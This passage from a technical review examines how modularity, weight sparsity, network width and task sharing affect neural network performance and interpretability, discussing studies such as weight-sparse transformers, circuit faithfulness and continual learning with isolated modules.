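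Activation similarity reduced accuracy less than weight similarity did, but it often failed to produce a map. At the highest strength on MNIST, about 21% of all pairs of units had almost perfectly correlated activity, compared with 12% under weight similarity. Training had satisfied the penalty by making some pairs nearly identical while leaving many other neighbours unrelated. Similar units were often as far apart as in a control network with random positions. A small drop in accuracy is therefore evidence that organization does little harm to accuracy only if the network has become organized.

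Weight similarity can lower accuracy on clean images but improve performance when there is noise. When Truong and Hasson added noise to the weights leading to the output layer, MNIST accuracy fell by 5 to 10% with weight similarity and 10 to 20% with activation similarity, and weight similarity also did better than the controls. With noisy images, networks trained at a penalty strength of 3 matched or outperformed the controls in some cases.

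Earlier topographic models of vision and language also had mixed results. In Truong and Hasson's review, performance fell in models by Margalit and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues, and stayed level or rose slightly in models by Poli and colleagues and by Deb and colleagues. TopoLM, a language model by Rathi and colleagues, belongs to both groups.

The broad type of penalty does not explain this pattern. Lu and Deb both made neighbouring units similar, but only Lu's model lost performance. Margalit and Poli both related the similarity of units to the distance between them, but only Margalit's model lost performance. The penalty's strength is a more likely explanation, since the MNIST results changed from a gain to a loss as the penalty grew. The models also differ in their tasks, architectures and starting networks, so identifying the cause would require a comparison that matches all of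 these.

Connection-length experiments need equally careful baselines. Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025) separate the effects of sparsity and connection length in *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*. Their recurrent networks have 131 units at random positions on a circle, with fewer than 10% of the possible connections between them, and training can replace connections but not exceed this limit. The baseline ignores wiring cost, so any difference in performance should come mainly from the placement and strength of connections rather than their number. Truong and Hasson list this work among the studies in which performance stayed level or improved slightly, which suggests that shorter wiring need not reduce performance much once a network is sparse.

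## Sparse weights and the effect of network width

Training had removed about 90% of the parameters by the time modules emerged in Soligo and colleagues' agents, and that sparsity alone may have caused some of the separation. A general limit on weights can be applied without defining clusters or giving neurons positions. Experiments with such limits also provide the clearest measurements of how a network's width, the number of neurons in each layer, affects the trade-off.

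### Shrinking weights and counting them

L1 regularization and weight decay, also called L2 regularization, both penalize large weights more than small ones. The L0 norm instead counts the weights that are not zero, whatever their size. A hard limit on L0 caps the number of nonzero weights, for example at 10,000.

Suppose a module has four cross weights with ideal values of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and independent inputs with variance one. The formulas for the one-weight network then apply to each weight separately:

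| Rule | Resulting weights | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| L2 with $\lambda = 0.2$ | 0.83, 0.42, 0.17, 0.08 | 0.018 |
| L1 with $\lambda = 0.2$ | 0.8, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.065 |
| At most two nonzero weights | 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.025 |

L1 and the hard limit both remove the two smallest weights, but L1 raises the loss 2.6 times as much because it also shrinks each of the others by 0.2. L2 raises the loss least here but removes no weights.

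Gradient descent cannot use L0 directly. Reducing a weight from 0.2 to 0.19 does not change the number of nonzero weights, so the penalty's gradient is zero. Researchers therefore either replace the count with a smooth approximation or delete the smallest weights during training.

None of these rules refers to modules. A layer that keeps 1% of its weights at random positions still has a clusterability of about $1/k$. But if a task has separate parts, the connections between those parts may be the least useful and the first to be removed. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2012), Clune, Mouret and Lipson found that penalizing the number of connections in evolved networks raised both modularity and performance, much as penalizing connection length did.

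### An early test of L1, L2 and dropout

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (*Clustering units in neural networks*, 2022) tested ordinary regularization on 270 small networks that classified handwritten digits. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They tried 30 settings of L1, L2 and dropout, with nine runs of each.

They based their modularity score on what neurons do. They measured the similarity of each pair of neurons in eight ways, including how strongly the two neurons' activity varied together and how similarly the neurons affected the output. They then searched for the grouping with the highest Newman score, using these similarities in place of connection weights.

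Lange and colleagues expected L1 to raise the modularity score, L2 to have no effect and dropout to lower it. Instead, dropout raised it by far the most, while L1 and L2 had smaller effects. L1 and L2 may have had similar effects because both left comparable shares of weights within 0.001 of zero. Dropout raised the score by making the neurons in each group nearly identical, perhaps so that one could replace another that was switched off. Lange and colleagues suggest that this may also explain why dropout made weights more clusterable in Filan and colleagues' networks. A group of nearly identical neurons scores well, but it is a poor module for someone who wants each group to do a different job.

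Accuracy collapsed only under extremely strong regularization. Lange and colleagues discarded the 21 networks that scored below 80% on test images, so their modularity curves leave out the runs that regularization harmed most. The 80% threshold is low for this task, where small networks usually reach about 98%. A network could lose well over ten points of accuracy and still count toward the average, so the curves are a poor guide to how much modularity can be gained with only a small loss of accuracy.

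### Keeping only the largest weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set a hard limit on the number of nonzero weights (L0) in transformers. After every training step, they keep the same fraction of weights in each matrix, choosing those largest in magnitude, and set the rest to zero. Zeroed weights still receive gradients, so one can return if its next update makes it large enough to displace another.

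Training starts with all the weights and gradually lowers the limit on how many can be nonzero, usually over the first half of the run. Another rule protects up to four weights per neuron, so that fewer neurons lose all influence. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. On a toy language task, a smooth approximation of an L0 penalty gave a slightly higher loss than the hard limit at every level of sparsity.

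Most of the models have eight layers and a width of 2,048, which implies roughly 400 million weights, including those set to zero. They learned to predict the next token, or text fragment, in Python code written by GPT-4 models. Gao and colleagues also kept only the largest quarter of activations at most points in the network, so weight sparsity is not the only constraint.

To measure how easy the models are to understand, they wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers each. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to decide whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines whether `.add` or `+=` should come next.

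For each task, a pruning program searches for the smallest circuit that still performs well. The circuit's nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to the list of numbers that all layers share. The program gives each node an on-off switch and trains the switches to minimize the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes left on. A node that is off always outputs its average activation over the training text (mean ablation). The usual target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

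A circuit's size is the number of edges, or nonzero weights, between its nodes. Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without the limit) with a similar pretraining loss, which is the loss on general Python text. This held at every target loss. The circuits were also necessary, since switching off only a circuit's nodes in the intact model badly damaged its performance on the task.

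Part of the 16-fold difference arises because the program deletes nodes, but circuit size is counted in edges. Nearly every weight between the remaining nodes of a dense model is nonzero, and each nonzero weight counts as an edge. If 20 nodes feed another 20, the dense circuit has 400 edges, while a sparse circuit with the same nodes may have a few dozen. Counting nodes would give a stricter comparison.

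The circuits do support precise explanations. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. In another circuit, the model estimates how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

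### How width moves the frontier

Gao and colleagues plot pretraining loss against average circuit size. When the total number of weights is fixed, reducing the number of nonzero weights (L0) makes circuits smaller but raises the loss, moving the model along the frontier between loss and circuit size. Widening the model, with the same number of layers, moves the whole frontier toward lower loss and smaller circuits. If L0 stays fixed while the model grows, both loss and circuit size fall.

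A wider model can always reproduce a narrower one by leaving its extra neurons unconnected, so its best possible loss is no higher. Under a fixed limit on nonzero weights, it also has fewer weights per neuron. A limit of 10,000 allows an average of 10 per receiving neuron in a matrix connecting 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others, but only 5 in a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix. The extra neurons reduce the need for one neuron to perform several unrelated computations, and for further connections to cancel the interference between them. Spare neurons can also hold copies of shared computations, as described earlier for modules that need the same intermediate result.

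The larger matrix also offers more ways to place the 10,000 nonzero weights. Recording their positions takes about 101,000 bits, compared with about 81,000 in the smaller matrix. Training can use this freedom to choose better connections, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best ones.

Width seems to help even without this choice. Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020), in *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?*, widened networks but removed connections at random before training, so that the number of weights stayed the same. The removed connections never came back. These are their results for ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs:

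| Width | Weights in dense network | Accuracy, dense | Accuracy with 11.7 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.7 million | 68.03% | 68.03% |
| 90 | 22.8 million | 69.11% | 69.56% |
| 128 | 45.7 million | 70.22% | 70.02% |
| 181 | 90.7 million | 70.91% | 70.66% |
| 256 | 180.6 million | 71.89% | 70.53% |

At a width of 181, the sparse network gained 2.63 points over the narrow one, while the dense network gained 2.88 with almost eight times as many weights. Accuracy stopped improving at greater widths. Training and test accuracy fell at about the same width, so very sparse networks seem hard to train. *Artificial Neural Networks generated by Low Discrepancy Sequences* (2021) reports the same pattern at about 70,400 weights, where wider, sparser networks mostly matched or beat the dense one until they became too sparse.

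Golubeva and colleagues also saw gains in linear networks, where extra width does not allow more complicated functions. They suggest that a wide, sparse network behaves more like an infinitely wide one at the start of training. Their experiments measure only accuracy, so they support Gao and colleagues' finding that extra width can offset the performance loss from sparsity. They do not test whether width also shrinks circuits, and the evidence for that comes from the transformers.

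Gao and colleagues measured how understandable a model is by the size of its circuits, and also by how well those circuits work if each node can take only two values, on or off. Increasing the total number of weights generally improved the second measure too, though the results were noisy. With the total fixed, allowing more nonzero weights usually improved the second measure but made circuits larger, so the best level of sparsity depends on which measure matters more to the analyst.

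### The price in parameters and compute

Doubling the width quadruples the number of entries in each matrix, even if the number of nonzero weights stays the same. Ordinary training hardware stores and multiplies the zeros too. Specialized circuits on graphics processors multiply dense blocks of numbers very quickly, but they gain little from zeros scattered at random. On Nvidia's H100, these circuits can do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip, which can handle scattered weights.

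Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and use as dense models of comparable ability. This is a compute ratio of 0.1% to 1%, meaning that a dense baseline would match a sparse model after using that fraction of the sparse model's training compute. Comparisons at equal loss, such as the 16-fold result, do not show this difference.

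Some of the inefficiency comes from engineering problems that better software could reduce. Many neurons end up unused, and the optimizer keeps full-size records for weights that are zero. But Gao and colleagues argue that scattered weights can never be as efficient as dense blocks, even on hardware designed for sparse weights, because the chip needs extra space to route each weight separately. Training longer, on more text, lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

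*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* also reports difficulty in scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models interpretable, and its conference version repeats this limit. GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, is above that range.

Later models exceed this number, but they are much less sparse. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses transformers with 415.7 million parameters, trained to predict steps in formal mathematical proofs. At 75% sparsity, about 104 million weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues describe the difficulty of keeping a broadly capable model easy to understand as it grows. These larger models do not overcome that difficulty, because they are denser and trained on one narrow kind of text.

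Gao and colleagues do not expect to train leading models with sparse weights because doing so takes too much compute. They instead tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between the two models' activations. By changing one channel in the sparse model and mapping that change onto the dense model, they could make the dense model more likely to produce the wrong kind of quotation mark. This method lets researchers study a dense model without making it sparse, but it leaves the dense model's modules as entangled as before.

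### Why small circuits may not be separate

A circuit found by pruning may differ from what the intact model does. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori repeated the main comparison on three English tasks, counting nodes instead of edges, which removes the automatic advantage of sparse models. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two tasks. On the third, only some of them did, and the difference was smaller.

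Drori then pruned a model on a nonsense task, which was to predict "is" after a sentence with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. The pruned model reached over 95% accuracy with about 30 nodes, while the sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so pruning must have built it out of parts that do other things.

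In another task, the model had to predict the pronoun that matches the first of two names. All the prompts used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by predicting the pronoun that does not match the second name. Drori ran the pruning program 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the intact model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on such prompts.

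Drori mostly set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their average values (mean ablation). This usually gave smaller circuits and may have given less faithful ones, so the examples don't directly measure errors in Gao and colleagues' circuits. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is a weak test too. In their early experiments, circuits were much harder to keep working when the other nodes took values from random text instead of their averages.

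A faithful circuit can still share most of its nodes with another. Suppose two circuits have 10 nodes each and share 8 of them, while two others have 160 nodes each and share none. The circuits in the first pair are 16 times smaller, but deleting one also destroys most of the other. Deleting either circuit in the second pair leaves the other intact.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds signs of this in Gao and colleagues' own models. As the number of nonzero weights fell, circuits for differently worded versions of one task overlapped more, but the overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a comparable amount. This suggests that the nodes were serving more functions, rather than that the model was using a single mechanism for all versions of a task. Gao and colleagues also note that some nodes in their circuits, especially those for complex tasks,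 take part in other tasks.

The circuit for closing strings is not isolated either. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. If we treated these four parts as a module, 78% of its connections to the rest of the network would not be used for closing strings. Gao and colleagues count such edges to judge how easily an analyst could trace a circuit without knowing the task. Other circuits have more of them. For example, the six channels that track bracket nesting have 283 edges.

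A better frontier for circuit size is therefore weak evidence that separating a network into modules now reduces task performance less. To test this claim, an experimenter would have to remove the circuit for one task at several widths and measure the damage to the other tasks. In their necessity test, Gao and colleagues measure only the damage to the task whose circuit they remove.

### Whether single weights have a clear role

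Another approach is to ignore circuits and examine weights one at a time, across all kinds of text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set a single MLP weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python functions to describe those places, such as those where the current word is *import* or *from*.

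To score a function, they kept the weight at zero except in the places in the text that the function selected, and measured how much of the lost performance returned. They also did the reverse, restoring the weight only in the other places. A weight passed if the selected places accounted for at least 75% of its effect and the other places for at most 25%. The function could select no more than half of the text, which rules out functions that include everything. The strictest test also required the score to hold reliably on ten new samples of text.

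| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | On one new sample | Reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. Drori's two models make the best comparison because they share an architecture and a training set. The sparse one has about six times as many weights that pass the strictest test. The abstract gives a higher range, 12 to 31%, for the share of interpretable weights in sparse models. The rates depend on which language model writes the descriptions and differed by up to about 30 percentage points on the looser tests, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

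Most of the surviving weights in sparse models still lack a reliable short description. Some of them may have a clear role that the method cannot express, since nearly all the functions use only two or three neighbouring tokens. Among weights with a large effect on the loss, about a quarter passed in the sparse models.

A weight with a clear role can still serve many tasks. For example, a weight that matters after the word *import* affects every program with an import statement. Sorting such weights into modules requires knowing which tasks depend on them. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also found that a single neuron could combine several roles. One neuron responded to numbers in general, but its nine incoming weights covered different cases, such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

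### Width under a modularity penalty

No study seems to have varied width alone under a penalty on connections between clusters or on connection length. The closest is *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, where modules took longer to emerge in larger networks. However, the hidden layers grew in proportion to the number of task dimensions, so the harder task could have caused the delay.

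The results for sparse networks give some reason to expect that extra width would help. Separating a network completely into four equal modules removes three quarters of the possible weights between two layers. The sparse network of width 128 in Golubeva and colleagues' table has also lost about three quarters of its weights, but its accuracy is only 0.2 points below the dense network's, so losing that many connections evidently does little harm in itself.

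The positions of the missing connections also matter. When each neuron receives input from a random quarter of the previous layer, a signal can reach almost every neuron within two or three layers. With four separate modules, a signal that starts in one never reaches the others, however wide the network is.

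## When tasks gain from sharing and when they gain from separation

Training on one task can improve performance on another (cross-task transfer) or harm it (interference), and complete separation prevents both. Whether a module can use what another has learned depends on how similar their tasks are and how much data each has.

### Pooling the data of two tasks

Suppose two tasks each require estimating one number. Task 1 has $n_1$ examples, each equal to the true value plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Task 2 has $n_2$ examples with the same noise, but its true value differs from Task 1's by $\delta$.

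A separated network averages only task 1's examples to estimate task 1's value, so its expected squared error is $\sigma^2/n_1$. A network with one shared parameter averages all the examples. This reduces the noise but moves the estimate toward task 2's value, and the error on task 1 becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n_1+n_2} + \left(\frac{n_2}{n_1+n_2}\right)^2\delta^2$$

Pooling beats separation when this is below $\sigma^2/n_1$, which simplifies to

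$$\delta^2 < \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $n_1 = 100$ and $n_2 = 900$, the two are equal at a $\delta$ of about 0.105:

| Difference $\delta$ | Task 1 error, pooled | Task 1 error, separate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| 0.105 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.204 | 0.010 |

If the tasks are identical, separation makes task 1's error ten times as large but raises task 2's only from 0.0010 to 0.0011. Pooling is better under the same condition for both tasks, but the choice changes the error far more for the task with less data. An average over all tasks, weighted by their data, can therefore hide most of the damage that separation does to a small task.

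The cost of separation vanishes as task 1 gets more data of its own. For identical tasks it is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n_1} - \frac{\sigma^2}{n_1+n_2}$$

which is always less than $\sigma^2/n_1$. With $n_2$ still at 900, the cost falls from 0.009 at 100 examples to 0.0005 at 1,000 and 0.000008 at 10,000.

More data can also change which design is better. At $\delta = 0.05$, pooling has the lower error in the table. With 100 times as much data for both tasks, the separate error drops to 0.0001, while the pooled error stays at about 0.002 because it now comes almost entirely from the difference between the tasks. Two tasks that look identical in a small dataset may therefore be better learned separately in a large one.

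If each module has its own copy of a computation that several tasks need, each copy learns only from its own module's examples. With four identical tasks that have equal numbers of examples, the expected error in each copy is four times that of a single shared copy, and adding neurons does not reduce it.

A network does not have to choose between full pooling and full separation. It can take a weighted average of the two tasks' separate estimates, with weight $v$ on task 2's. The best weight is

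$$v = \frac{\sigma^2/n_1}{\sigma^2/n_1 + \sigma^2/n_2 + \delta^2}$$

At $\delta = 0.105$, where pooling and separation both have an error of 0.010, this weight is 0.45 and the error is 0.0055. At $\delta = 0.5$, the best weight is only 0.04 and the error is 0.0096, hardly better than the 0.010 from separation. In this model, some sharing is always at least slightly better than none, provided $\delta$ is known well enough to set the weight. A network that has to estimate $\delta$ from the same few examples will gain less from sharing.

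### Weak connections and noisy estimates

In the pooling example, the tasks share a parameter. Modules can also share a signal, as in the earlier one-weight network, where the output depends on another module's input $x_2$ with strength $s$. The calculation for that network assumed perfect knowledge of the task. With $n$ examples and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the outputs, training can only estimate the cross weight, with a variance of about $\sigma^2/n$.

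If the network keeps the connection, this estimation error adds about $\sigma^2/n$ to the squared error on new data. If it drops the connection, it adds $s^2$. Dropping it therefore lowers the test error when

$$s^2 < \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

When $s = 0.05$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, keeping the connection adds 0.01 to the error with 100 examples, while dropping it adds 0.0025, so the separated network does better. The two are equal at 400 examples. With 10,000 examples, keeping the connection adds only 0.0001 and dropping it still adds 0.0025, so the separated network does worse.

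More data reduces the performance loss from separating modules that share a parameter, because each module eventually learns the parameter by itself. But more data increases the loss from separating modules that share a signal. No amount of data about $x_1$ reveals an independent $x_2$, and the loss approaches $s^2$.

A modularity penalty can also lower test loss while raising training loss. A penalty on the absolute size of cross weights sets the small ones to zero, and with little data those are the weights that training estimates worst relative to their size. Because this gain comes from weak connections in small datasets, a frontier measured on a small dataset will be too optimistic for a larger one.

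### Learning fast or running tasks at once

Sebastian Musslick, Jonathan Cohen and their collaborators have studied a different benefit of separation, the ability to carry out several tasks in one pass. They distinguish multi-task learning, which is training one network on several tasks, from multitasking, which is performing several tasks at once. They first found a conflict between the two in shallow networks on simple synthetic tasks. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (Ravi, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the conflict also arises in deep networks.

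The network controlled a simulated drone over an ocean with whales, dolphins, orcas and boats. It had two inputs, a GPS position and a camera image, and two outputs, a location in the image and a type of object. Each of the four combinations of an input and an output is a task.

With shared representations, the two tasks that start from the GPS input share one set of hidden neurons, and the two that start from the image share another. If the network has to turn the GPS position into a location and the image into an object type at the same time, both sets of hidden neurons and both outputs are active. The GPS neurons then also send a prediction to the object output, and the image neurons send one to the location output, so each output receives two predictions. Using separate hidden neurons for each of the four tasks avoids this crosstalk, but training on one task then cannot help the network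 learn another.

Ravi and colleagues controlled sharing with gates that multiply each hidden unit's activity by a number between 0 and 1, set separately for each task. They froze the gates so that tasks shared between 0% and 100% of their hidden units, and trained the other weights as usual. More overlap made learning faster but raised the error when the network performed two tasks at once. Even at 0% overlap, the network made some errors when multitasking. Giving the tasks separate hidden units therefore did not fully prevent interference, because some crosstalk came from another source.

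In another experiment, they let the network learn its gates, starting from heavy sharing, and varied how often it practised two tasks together, from never to 90% of the time. Every condition used the same examples in the same order. With more joint practice, the network learned more slowly and its hidden activity for different tasks became less alike, especially in the later layers. Training the network to perform tasks simultaneously was enough to separate them, without any penalty on connections.

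Is the slower learning worth it? Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, worked out when an agent should be indifferent. On each trial the agent faces $\alpha$ tasks, each worth one unit of reward. With separate representations it does them all at once. With shared ones it does them in sequence and loses $C$ on the second task, $2C$ on the third, and so on. If $F_{\text{sep}}$ and $F_{\text{sh}}$ are the expected numbers of successes per task over the agent's lifetime, with later trials discounted if the agent values them less, the break-even cost is

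$$C = \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha]\left(1 - F_{\text{sep}}/F_{\text{sh}}\right)}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(\alpha-1)]}$$

In their simulations, Sagiv and colleagues assumed that 70% of trials have one task, 10% have two, 10% have three and 10% have four. The formula then reduces to $C = 1.6\,(1 - F_{\text{sep}}/F_{\text{sh}})$. Suppose the agent reaches a 50% success rate after 200 trials with shared representations and after 400 with separate ones. Over 1,000 undiscounted trials, it has about 800 successes per task with sharing and 600 with separation, so sharing is better unless $C$ exceeds 0.4. Over 10,000 trials, the threshold falls to about 0.03. A longer horizon therefore favors separation, for much the same reason that plentiful training data does.

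The learning curves in this model are assumptions chosen to make sharing faster. Sagiv and colleagues found that the agent gave up its better long-run option for the faster start over a wide range of the model's settings.

Ravi and colleagues gave a similar choice to an agent that trained a real network for 5,000 trials without knowing the penalty for working in sequence. The agent estimated its future reward under each kind of training and picked the better one. It chose sequential work less often as the penalty rose. Its reward over 15 runs came close to that of the better fixed strategy, except where the two strategies were nearly equal and the agent took longer to learn which was better. Sharing seemed to become more valuable when the experimenters added noise to the inputs. This agrees with the pooling condition, in which a larger $\sigma^2$ means that tasks must differ more before separation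 is better.

Making the network wider may not remove the conflict. Sagiv and colleagues cite earlier work in which even modest overlap sharply limited how many tasks a network could run at once, largely regardless of its size. But the conflict matters only when someone needs several answers from a single pass. As Ravi and colleagues note, one can run several copies of a shared network side by side, which takes more memory and computation.

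### Training on one task after another

Interference is more serious when a network learns its tasks in sequence, because training on a new task can overwrite what it learned from an old one. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (Korte, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) and *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) use the same experiment to examine when separate modules prevent such overwriting. The networks train on task A, then task B, then task A again.

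In each task, a network learns where six plants belong on a circular dial in summer and in winter. The winter position is the summer position plus a fixed angle, which is the task's rule. Task B has six new plants, and its rule is the same as task A's, slightly different (near) or very different (far).

Korte and colleagues compared a recurrent network of 50 units with a modular one split into two groups of 25. In the modular network, the plant inputs for task A go only to one group and those for task B only to the other, and both groups connect to the same output layer. They multiplied all the starting weights by 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 2. With 305 training sequences, this made about 3,050 networks.

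The size of a network's starting weights affects how it learns. In the lazy regime, the weights start large and the hidden layer already responds differently to every input, so training can fit the task with small adjustments. In the rich regime, the weights start tiny, and the hidden responses form almost from nothing during training and end up varying in only a few directions. Korte and colleagues confirmed the difference by counting how many directions account for 99% of the variation in hidden activity. That number fell sharply as the starting weights shrank.

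Both kinds of network learned A and B almost perfectly. The modular network stayed accurate when it returned to A, whatever the rule and the starting weights. The single network did about as well when its starting weights were large or when the two rules were the same. It drifted toward B's rule only when its starting weights were small and the rules differed, and its accuracy on A fell most in the far condition at the smallest scales. The software scales starting weights by a factor of 1 by default, so the modular network's advantage was clearest in networks that start with far smaller weights than usual.

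The modular network's low interference follows almost entirely from its design. During task B, the group for task A receives no input. Its units have no biases, so their activity is zero, and so is the gradient for every weight into or out of them. Training on B can change only four parameters that affect task A, the biases of the output layer. The group for task B still has its random starting weights when B begins, so transfer from task A can occur only through those four biases, even when the rules are identical. The experiment is more informative about the single network, which often avoided interference without any separation.

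The design also makes one of the papers' main claims hard to accept as it stands. Korte and colleagues report that, with small starting weights, the modular network uses overlapping directions of hidden activity for similar tasks and more nearly perpendicular ones for dissimilar tasks. But if only one group is active in each task, the two tasks use different units, so their directions must be perpendicular in every condition. The main text of both papers describes grouping the inputs by feature, while an appendix to the later paper describes grouping them by task. Comparing by season could produce the graded pattern, but it would not measure overlap between the tasks.

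The pattern was the same with groups of 6, 12, 25 or 50 units, and with one to three recurrent layers. The modular network had 1,850 recurrent parameters and the single one 3,100, so extra parameters cannot explain its advantage. When Korte and colleagues sent every input to both groups, the reduction in interference shrank, even though the recurrent connections were still as separate. The pattern held when they instead restored up to half of all possible connections between the groups. In these experiments, sending each task's data to its own module mattered at least as much as cutting every connection between modules.

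### Isolated experts for separate classes

Bazhenov, Grubas and Putkaradze (2026), in *The Neural Division of Labor*, make a similar comparison for image classification. They use spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses, as neurons in the brain do. After some shared convolutional layers, the network splits into one module per class, called an expert. Each expert has its own hidden neurons and output, with no connections to the other experts.

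They trained ordinary networks and copied the weights into spiking ones. To train the experts they used a "push-pull" loss, the logarithm of the total hidden activity minus the logarithm of the activity in the correct expert. It reaches zero only if every other expert is silent. For comparison, they trained fully connected networks both with this loss and with ordinary cross-entropy:

| Dataset | Connected, cross-entropy | Connected, push-pull | Isolated experts |
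|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.18% | 98.15% | 98.15% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.67% | 91.68% | 91.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.82% | 83.27% | 82.74% |

On MNIST, isolation removed about 187,000 of 460,000 parameters with no visible loss of accuracy, a much larger cut than in the CIFAR-10 network of Golechha and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 result here is weaker evidence, because each expert had only five neurons per hidden layer and isolation removed only about 2,700 of 352,000 parameters. All three differences are also small enough to be chance, since sampling error alone is about 0.4 points at 83% accuracy with 10,000 test images.

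The division suits the task well because recognizing a 3 does not require the result of recognizing a 7, and every expert can use all the features from the shared layers. Those layers train on data from all ten classes, so the experts separate only after the part of the network where sharing data probably helps most.

Bazhenov and colleagues also trained the networks on some of the digits first and the rest later. In the later training, the only data for the old digits were noisy copies of each digit's average image. Accuracy dropped to 20–30% in the connected network with cross-entropy, but stayed at 80–90% in the network with isolated experts. However, the researchers had frozen the old experts' weights. When they let these weights change, with 0 to 8 as the old digits and 9 as the new one, accuracy on the old digits fell to about 40%, and the network labelled many of them as 9.

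Isolation alone therefore did not protect the old experts. The push-pull loss is a likely reason, because every image of a 9 trains all the other experts to be less active. In Korte and colleagues' modular network, the inactive module received no gradient, so it needed no freezing. Here, isolation helps by making it clear which weights to freeze.

The advantage shrank when the digits arrived one at a time, though the connected networks still did worse than the isolated experts. The text gives the isolated experts' final accuracy as 54%, but a figure caption gives it as about 40%. The paper's CIFAR-10 accuracy is also inconsistent, at about 66% in the introduction and 82.7% in the table, so small differences in this paper deserve little weight.

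### Dividing a task in the right place

Separation helps when a task divides into parts, but the imposed boundary has to fall where those parts meet.

Suppose the output should be $(x_1+x_2)^2$, with independent standard normal inputs. One network has a module for $x_1$ and a module for $x_2$, and adds their outputs. Expanding the square gives $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + 2x_1x_2$. The modules cannot produce the last term, which accounts for half of the output's variance. Another network first computes $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ and gives one to each module. The module that receives the sum can square it, so this network can produce the output exactly. Both networks have two completely separate modules after the first layer, so a modularity score that covers only those later layers cannot distinguish them.

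The experiments so far in this section used divisions that fit their tasks, so they show the benefit of a good boundary but not the damage from a bad one. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* is more relevant here because its method finds the boundary during training. In the basic task, each of four outputs is a nonlinear function of one of four inputs. The network starts fully connected, with three hidden layers of 32 neurons.

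The experimenters add noise to each neuron's activity $h$, with a variance proportional to $|h|^\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$ the noise has the same strength whatever the neuron does, and no modules form. At $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$, where more active neurons are noisier, four modules emerge. They also derive a penalty that has the same effect without noise:

$$P = \sum_{\text{layers}} \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\,|h_i|^\alpha$$

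At $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary weight decay, which does not change when a rotation mixes the signals of different inputs, so it does not favor keeping them apart. With a larger $\alpha$, sending an irrelevant signal along a path increases the penalty even if a later weight cancels the signal. The effect depends on the activation function. Modules formed clearly with leaky ReLU and less clearly with tanh or sigmoid, but they did not form in a linear network on this task.

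To test whether the penalty could handle inputs that do not match the task's parts, the experimenters rotated two of the four inputs by 45 degrees before applying the functions. The rotation mixes the two inputs into a sum and a difference, much as in the example of the square. The trained network had three modules in its first layer, where the two mixed inputs shared one, and four in every later layer. When the task instead mixed two of the outputs, the network kept four modules until the last layer and mixed the two outputs there. In both cases, fixing four modules in every layer beforehand would have blocked a necessary connection.

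The same paper reports a large benefit on new combinations of inputs, called compositional generalization, but in networks with modules built in from the start. The experimenters trained these with weight decay alone, without the noise-motivated penalty. One task was to learn the bell-shaped function

$$f(x_1,x_2) = e^{-2(x_1^2+x_2^2)}$$

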